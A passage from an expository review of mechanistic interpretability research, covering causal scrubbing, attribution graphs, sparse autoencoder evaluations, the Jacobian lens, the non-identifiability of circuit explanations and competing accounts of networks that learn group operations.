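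Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing activations in ways that shouldn't change performance if the explanation is right. Suppose a network takes three numbers, and a researcher claims that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, a later part combines the answers with "or", and the third number is irrelevant. If the claim is right, we can replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. We can also replace anything that depends only on the third number with its value on a random input. Causal scrubbing works back from the output to the inputs and makes every replacement the explanation allows in the same run. Interchange interventions, by contrast, usually patch one site at a time and look for a predicted change.

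Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The most detailed hypothesis recovered 72 per cent, on a scale where 0 is the model's performance with shuffled labels and 100 is its original performance. Less detailed versions recovered 84 and 88 per cent, because they permit fewer replacements.

They also tested the simple account of induction heads, in which the keys carry only the previous token and the queries and values carry only the current one. On web text where induction was likely to help, this account recovered 35 per cent of the performance of a two-layer model. A revised account, which let the heads match three tokens in a row and receive information through some additional routes, recovered 86 per cent. Elhage and colleagues had confirmed the simple account on repeated random tokens, so it seems to describe a real mechanism that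 is only part of what the heads do on ordinary text.

Redwood Research never published a comparable headline figure for the IOI circuit in this work. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, later called the IOI results "mediocre". One of the researchers wrote in the comments that they no longer knew what such percentages meant. A score of 95% would suggest that an explanation was basically correct, but 50% could mean either that it was wrong or that it lacked many minor details.

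A high score on causal scrubbing isn't conclusive either, because the method can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also give a higher score to an account that leaves out attention heads like the negative name movers, which lower performance on the test sentences. Scrambling these heads can raise the score and make up for something else the account is missing.

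### A common benchmark

Different studies test their circuits in different ways, so it is hard to tell whether methods are improving. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compared methods on four tasks and five models. One track tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter for a task. The best methods either estimated each component's effect from gradients or similar calculations, or trained a mask to switch components off. The other track tests how well methods find where a model stores a variable. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn the directions that behave like the variable when patched, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

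A bigger circuit can usually get a better faithfulness score, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and takes the area under the curve instead of relying on a single score, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains. Entrants in that competition improved on earlier results by combining several methods and by discarding components whose effects were unstable. In the track for variables, they gained a lot from non-linear translations of the activations, but those gains should be treated with some caution because such translations need limits.

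Mueller and colleagues say their results increase confidence that the field has made real progress. That is fair for locating components, but a method can be the best at finding the right attention heads without showing what any of them does.

The IOI circuit is now a less useful test because it is so well known that an AI agent that "discovers" it may be reciting much of it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from memory, including the main classes of heads and the index numbers of individual heads. The answer wrongly credits the work to Anthropic, and it says the S-inhibition heads lower John's score directly, when in fact they redirect attention.

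### Attribution graphs

Because attention heads are polysemantic, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a five-step method to build circuits from features instead, one prompt at a time. It studies an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features.
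2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers to get a replacement model. On the 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. They had restricted these to prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.
3. For the prompt under study, they fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's.
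4. They draw a graph of the features active on that prompt. An edge's strength is the activation of the earlier feature times the weight between the two, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input.
5. They prune the graph. This typically removes nine nodes in ten, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by 20 per cent.

After the third step, the error terms guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. The error terms also feed into later features, but the graph doesn't show what produced them. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar features by hand. They tried to automate this but couldn't find a good enough method.

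Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of these patterns to the graphs.

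Evidence that a graph describes the original model has to come from interventions. The researchers typically reverse the sign of a group of features in the original model and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. Two choices made this test easier to pass. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions too, so they did not measure any effects through attention. In the acronym example, they also applied each intervention over the range of layers where it had the largest effect on the output.

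### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains several parallel paths. One computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5". Other paths use approximate values, such as "about 30" and "about 59", to estimate the sum at about 92. Together these paths determine the answer, since 95 is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

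The features like table entries are there for a mathematical reason. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is its total, measured from the threshold, then

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same inputs. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. The model therefore needs an intermediate step.

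Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features left the last-digit path alone. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading the 98 as 9 + 9 ending in 8. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but it gave 91. The 98 also doesn't rule out ordinary carrying, since 39 + 59 is 98. The ability to disturb the two paths separately is better evidence that they are distinct. Earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons instead of transcoder features, also supports this account, describing arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics".

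Haiku's own explanation of its method is different. In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model how it got the answer. Its response listed the steps as adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, which is how people explain addition in the texts it was trained on. The model apparently learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

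Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they don't show how well the method works on a typical prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, so other researchers can now look for failures. The announcement says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

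### Training models to have small circuits

Ordinary training doesn't reward small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't require. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and the researchers could trace some of them connection by connection.

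At a given size, a model with fewer non-zero weights predicts text less well. Making the whole model larger improves the trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers hadn't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has.

Barez and colleagues class sparse models among those made interpretable by design, which is what Rudin wanted for high-stakes decisions. But a circuit in a sparse model explains only that model. To learn about an existing model, researchers have to connect the two and show that they compute in the same way, and Gao and colleagues had only preliminary results on that.

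## Do the features that researchers extract belong to the model?

An attribution graph consists of features that a second network learned, so it can describe the language model correctly only if those features do. Researchers most often get features from a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They tend to trust the dictionary because the sum is close to the original activations and the entries are easy to label, but both can be true even if the model doesn't compute with those entries.

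### From activations to a dictionary

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run the language model over a large body of text and record the activation vector *x* at one layer for every token. The encoder turns each *x* into a long list of feature strengths, *z*. The decoder holds one direction *d* for each feature and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths:

*z* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

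*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*′

Training sets the directions, *W*, *b* and *b*′. In the basic version, *f* replaces negative values with zero. The dictionary is much larger than the vector: Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for vectors of 2,304 numbers from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Training minimises the average of

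loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could simply copy *x*, and *z* would be no easier to interpret than *x*. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, *x* is a sum of a few directions from a large set, and researchers hope that training recovers that set. Paulo and Belrose (2025) recall in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that some hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. That requires the features to be the units the model computes with. A more modest claim is that the dictionary is a convenient way to describe the activations.

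### How features get their names

Training produces directions without labels. To label a feature, a researcher can collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they share. With tens of thousands of features, researchers use a language model for this. Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 top texts per feature and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to identify that half. The label's score is the share of texts the second copy classified correctly.

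A high score means the label predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show that the feature has any causal role in the model, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

The label can also be wrong outside the texts that suggested it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a single neuron in BERT often shared a simple theme within one dataset, but a different theme in another. The same happened with directions that combined many neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of English. Scoring a label on held-out text from the same dataset would not expose the problem. For example, if every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the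 labels "doctor" and "male" predict a neuron's activity equally well (Lee, Liu and colleagues, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, 2026).

### Why a good reconstruction leaves the choice open

Suppose an autoencoder has learned strengths *z* and a decoder *D*, the table of all its directions. For any invertible matrix *M*, we can mix the strengths to get *Mz* and undo the mixing in the decoder:

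(*DM*⁻¹)(*Mz*) = *Dz*

Mixing the features together can leave the reconstruction identical, though every feature may then mean something else. We therefore can't use reconstruction error to determine which mixture the model uses. The sparsity penalty rules out many mixtures, because most of them make more features active, but it doesn't always leave the one the model uses.

Suppose a model uses two directions at right angles, one for words that start with L and one for lions. At "lake" only the first is active, and at "lion" both are, each with strength 1. All three of these dictionaries, whose directions have length 1, reconstruct both activations exactly:

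| Dictionary | Strengths at "lake" | Strengths at "lion" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with L" and "lion" | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| "Starts with L" and "lion minus starts with L" | 1, 0 | 2, 1.41 | 4.41 |
| "Starts with L" and "lion plus starts with L" | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 2.41 |

The model uses the first dictionary, which has a lower penalty than the second. But the third has the lowest penalty of all. In the third, "starts with L" is inactive at "lion" because the more specific feature also represents the first letter.

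Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to track a word's first letter but were inactive on some words starting with that letter. They named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and suspected that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity would not solve it. Anyone who used such a feature as a detector would miss the exceptions. The usual test of a label could easily miss them too, since it draws its negative examples at random and the exceptions may be rare.

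Sometimes several dictionaries fit a model's activations equally well. If a model represented the time of day as a point on a circle, with all times equally common, four directions at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock could express any time as a sum of at most two of them. Four directions halfway between those could do the same with the same average loss, so researchers could not use the activations to choose between the two sets.

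Nobody knows the correct dictionary for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from about 20 of them. They gave each autoencoder the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

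TopK's success in the easy setting shows that an autoencoder can recover the true features when the data have the assumed structure. The experiment also shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct data fairly well with a dictionary that is almost entirely wrong. It doesn't show how many features the best autoencoders miss in practice, because the designs other than TopK scored lower than the 85 per cent that one autoencoder in the same study reached on Gemma.

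### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, put autoencoders through the kind of randomisation test that some saliency maps had failed. They used public Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared each trained model with versions that had learned nothing. One version had the model's weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

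The researchers trained autoencoders on every version of the models, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B label them. Llama then used each label to judge whether the researchers had correctly marked the tokens that activated the feature. In the smallest models, features from trained networks scored higher than features from random ones. In the largest model, the scores overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

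One likely reason is that a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input. If a token enters with the same vector each time, its activations will have something in common, and a feature that responds to that one token is easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks usually responded to one or a few distinct tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, so they reflect something learned that the standard score doesn't measure. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They also cite an earlier study of chess-playing models, where autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

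Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained everything else. In another they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

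The baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders on all four standard measures. They scored 0.79 against the autoencoders' 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The last test measures whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

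This is less damning than "random" suggests, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions have similarities near 0, so this leaves plenty of room to learn. The fully frozen baselines did worse on some measures. With a frozen decoder, explained variance was 0.58, and the score for editing facts was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary version. But a frozen decoder matched the ordinary one at picking out concepts in at least one setting, where both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

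Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a critique of the evaluations, not a verdict on autoencoders. Researchers can answer it by routinely reporting these baselines. A new design that clearly beat them would provide better evidence that it had learned something about the model.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, which are set by a number called the seed. If autoencoders recover the model's own features, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the seed. Each learned 32,768 features. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximise the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two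 encoder directions and between the two decoder directions.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between autoencoders trained with different random seeds. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. In a dictionary of 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. An interpretable feature found in one training run may therefore be missing from the next, and any single run probably misses many. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not give a list of the features the model uses.

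The seed's effect depends on the autoencoder's design and training. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent agreement. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Using a looser rule that compared only decoder directions, they found that a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never.

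Removing the stable features hurt both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less than half as often, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Different runs found different unstable directions, but these lay in much the same region of the activation space, like the two sets of four directions on the clock face, so they weren't pure noise. Such a region may belong to the model even if no single direction in it does.

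Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from many runs and built new autoencoders from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoders reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Keeping only stable features is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that those features belong to the model. In the lion example, the wrong dictionary has the lowest loss, so every run might converge on it.

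The extracted features depend on the training text as well as the seed. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers found with chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If features are the model's own units, they should be good tools for detecting or changing what the model represents. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for both tasks on two Gemma models, and autoencoder features weren't competitive on either. The difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it, was better for detecting concepts. For steering, asking for the behaviour in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning.

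In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether features help probes when data is scarce, classes are unbalanced, labels are wrong or the test data is unlike the training data. If the features are meaningful concepts, they should help most in these cases, because the probe has fewer plausible answers to choose from. Probes using features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly reported in March 2025 that ordinary linear probes recognised harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, including on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

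These results count against using autoencoders as detectors, but they are weaker evidence about whether the features belong to the model. A probe or a difference in means learns from labelled examples of the concept being tested, while an autoencoder trains without those labels. A supervised method can therefore do better by finding a mixture of several real features that suits the task. Still, researchers can no longer cite superior performance as evidence that the autoencoder's features are the right units.

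In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend autoencoders for finding concepts that nobody had thought to label. Someone who already knows what to look for can collect examples and train a probe instead. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, they found features for approximate sizes without having to guess beforehand that the model estimated sums. A dictionary used this way can be incomplete and vary between runs, provided that researchers check each discovery with an intervention. Lee and colleagues also cite a practical success, in which researchers used features from Sieve, a set of autoencoders trained on code, to improve a model's performance on examples that needed regular expressions (a notation for describing patterns in text).

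Other researchers have changed the autoencoder's design. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries, so that general features have to be useful without the more specific ones, which should discourage absorption. But they were among the designs that recovered few directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Joshi and colleagues favour adding information that activations alone don't contain. Their sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, though, the method can't separate them.

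### Directions named by the model's own vocabulary

A different approach takes the directions from the language model itself. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. If *h* is the residual stream at some layer and *h*′ is the stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one, they compute

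*J* = average of ∂*h*′ / ∂*h*

over a thousand prompts. *J* describes how a small change at that layer typically affects the end of the network. Passing *Jh* through the model's normal output step gives a score for each token, and the top tokens are a reading of *h*. Averaging over prompts is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from whatever the model happens to be about to say. The method needs no second network and no labelling, because each direction comes with a token as its name.

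The researchers derived the directions from their effect on the output, so we should expect changing the directions to change the output. Stronger evidence comes from intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appeared when the lens was applied to the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the stream pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, which changed the answer from 8 to 6.

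They repeated this on 50 factual questions with a known intermediate step. The swap produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate steps took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model used the intermediate step before it had computed the answer. This counts against the possible objection that the direction for "spider" already partly encodes "8".

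Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these directions matter more than others that carry the same information. For 90 questions, they used the model's average activations to build a separate probe for the intermediate step. They split it into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, or 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-lens directions at their normal values. Few tests of autoencoder features compare a proposed part of the model so directly with what is left over.

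A concept's presence in a readout doesn't establish that the model uses it. In an experiment on eight passages, the passage's language appeared in the lens about equally often across four tasks. For one Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language, and changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

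The study supports the view that some nameable directions belong to the model's computation, at least in these Claude models and on these tasks. It doesn't show the same for features found by sparse autoencoders, because its directions came from another method. It also doesn't provide an inventory of the model's features. Sparse combinations of J-lens directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. In a broader test, which exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens beforehand. Numbers were the most weakly present and did poorly. The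 researchers couldn't tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them along directions that the lens doesn't capture.

Researchers still have to choose how to describe an activation. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so many combinations of J-lens directions can add up to the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues also choose among these combinations by requiring sparsity. They usually allow no more than 25 directions at a time, a limit they call somewhat arbitrary.

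The results on intermediate steps don't depend on the paper's comparison with conscious access in the brain. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the comparison. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the report was still changing during their exchanges with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore closer to a review than to a replication. Lens readings are also available for models with public weights, so other groups can repeat the swaps on those models.

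## Can incompatible explanations fit the same network?

Several dictionaries of features can fit a model's activations equally well, and researchers then can't tell from the activations which one the model uses. In statistical terms, the dictionary is not identifiable. A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its parameters *θ* always give different distributions *P* of the data:

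*θ* ≠ *θ*′ implies *P*(*θ*) ≠ *P*(*θ*′)

For example, if we only ever see the total of two numbers, we can't recover the numbers themselves, however many totals we collect.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied the idea of identifiability to explanations of networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. They call two explanations incompatible if both cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

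A later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), separates two causes of the problem. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations. For example, researchers who see only the outputs of a network that adds three numbers can't tell which two it adds first. The other is overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the behaviour, so a circuit containing just one of them can pass as faithful. Testing such circuits on more inputs won't help, because all the mechanisms exist and it is a mistake to present one as the whole explanation. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a partial example of overdetermination, because they take over only when other heads are missing.

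### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a language model, so Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1, check whether both are, and output 1 if only the first is true.

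The researchers tested two strategies that the field uses:

- Circuit first. They ran every possible part of the network on its own, with the rest deleted, and kept the parts that always gave the right answer. For each one, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations.
- Algorithm first. They wrote down a formula for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They kept only perfect matches.

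With the first strategy, 85 circuits passed. They averaged about 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. With the second, the researchers tried only two formulas. Both passed, and they found 159 ways to match the formulas' steps to neurons.

They then trained many more networks on simple logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

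These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, the paper reports that the circuit-first method gave 114,230 readings, while the algorithm-first method tried 56 formulas, of which four passed, in 12 places. Two of the four are "*A* or *B*, and not both" and "neither both nor neither". They use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high or a low activation counts as 1. The other two add a redundant step. The four formulas are therefore one algorithm written in four ways, although which neuron holds which step can still vary.

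The circuit readings differ more. One neuron in this network is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. It detects "neither" if only the highest level counts as "yes", but "not both" if the top two levels count. The researchers checked these readings against the activations without intervening, which is probably one reason so many more passed. They also allowed more kinds of gate than in the other strategy.

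Interventions therefore narrow the choice a great deal, but they can still leave a variable's location open. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly argues in general terms that an algorithm and a network can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without this showing where in the network each variable is.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several gates at once, though the decrease stopped being significant after four. Language models learn many tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations, but they are also much larger. In a bigger network that classified handwritten 0s and 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Choosing the simplest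 explanation didn't leave only one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

### What does a network learn when it learns a group?

Researchers have also disagreed about a single kind of network without setting out to find rival explanations. The dispute grew out of the Fourier account of modular addition, in which the network treats numbers as angles. On a clock with 12 hours, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines two angles *u* and *v* with identities such as

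cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*

It then scores each possible answer, with angle *w*, by cos(*u* + *v* − *w*), which is largest for the right answer. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Clock arithmetic is an example of a group, a set of elements with an associative rule for combining them, in which every element has an inverse. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Here the network receives two rearrangements and must name the single one equivalent to doing both in succession. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a version in which the network trains on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs and must work out the answers for the other 8,640.

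Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks solve all such tasks with representation theory, which treats the elements of a group as matrices. On their account, the network turns the inputs *x* and *y* into matrices *ρ*(*x*) and *ρ*(*y*) and multiplies them to get the matrix for the combined element. It then scores each candidate *z* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *ρ*(*xyz*⁻¹), which is largest when *z* is the right answer. For clock arithmetic the matrices are rotations, so the Fourier account is a special case.

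Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and reported a different algorithm, based on cosets. A coset is the set of elements obtained by combining every member of a smaller group with one fixed element. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 4 form a coset. In their account, a neuron's two inputs cancel out when the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of rearrangements outside that coset. Many such neurons together single out the answer. Stander and colleagues said they had completely reverse engineered these networks, and cited their disagreement with Chughtai and colleagues as an example of the difficulties of interpretability research.

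### How the two accounts fit together

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described real properties of the same neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't said how the network multiplies the matrices. The coset account was consistent with many possible weights, including some that would give wrong answers, and it left out one set of weights.

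We can describe the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' combined account without matrices. The network gives every place a different number. To judge a candidate answer, it considers each object in turn. Let *p* be the number of the place where the first rearrangement puts the object. Let *q* be the number of the place where the object would have to be for the second rearrangement to take it where the candidate says it ends up. The candidate then loses

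max(0, *q* − *p*)

points. If the candidate is right, *p* equals *q* for every object and it loses nothing. If it is wrong, some of the numbers differ. But the *p*s and the *q*s each include every place once, so the differences add up to zero. At least one of them must therefore be positive, and the candidate loses points.

Suppose there are three places, numbered 0, 1 and 3. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to place 2, object 2 to place 3 and object 3 to place 1, and the second swaps places 2 and 3. Here is how the network would judge the wrong answer that object 1 ends up in place 2, object 2 in place 3 and object 3 in place 1:

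| Object | Where it is after the first step | Where it would have to be | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place 2 (*p* = 1) | Place 3 (*q* = 3) | 2 |
| 2 | Place 3 (*p* = 3) | Place 2 (*q* = 1) | 0 |
| 3 | Place 1 (*p* = 0) | Place 1 (*q* = 0) | 0 |

With five objects, this takes 25 neurons, one for each pair of a starting place and a final place. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size. The number of neurons explains this, because the smallest complete circuit for the less common one needs 100.

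### Proofs of model performance

Interventions hadn't settled the dispute. Stander and colleagues had run several to support the coset account, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the account could not describe, the results still seemed to support it.

Wu and colleagues instead turned explanations into proofs of a network's accuracy, a method that Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced for networks that find the largest of four numbers. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and does the following:

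1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a minimum for how far the idealised network scores the right answer above all the others.
3. It calculates a maximum for how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the minimum is larger than the maximum. The real network must get all of these right.

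A wrong explanation produces a low guarantee rather than a false one, because the program checks everything against the real weights. Running all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding, so the proof has to be faster than that. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for running every pair, and the advantage grows with the size of the group.

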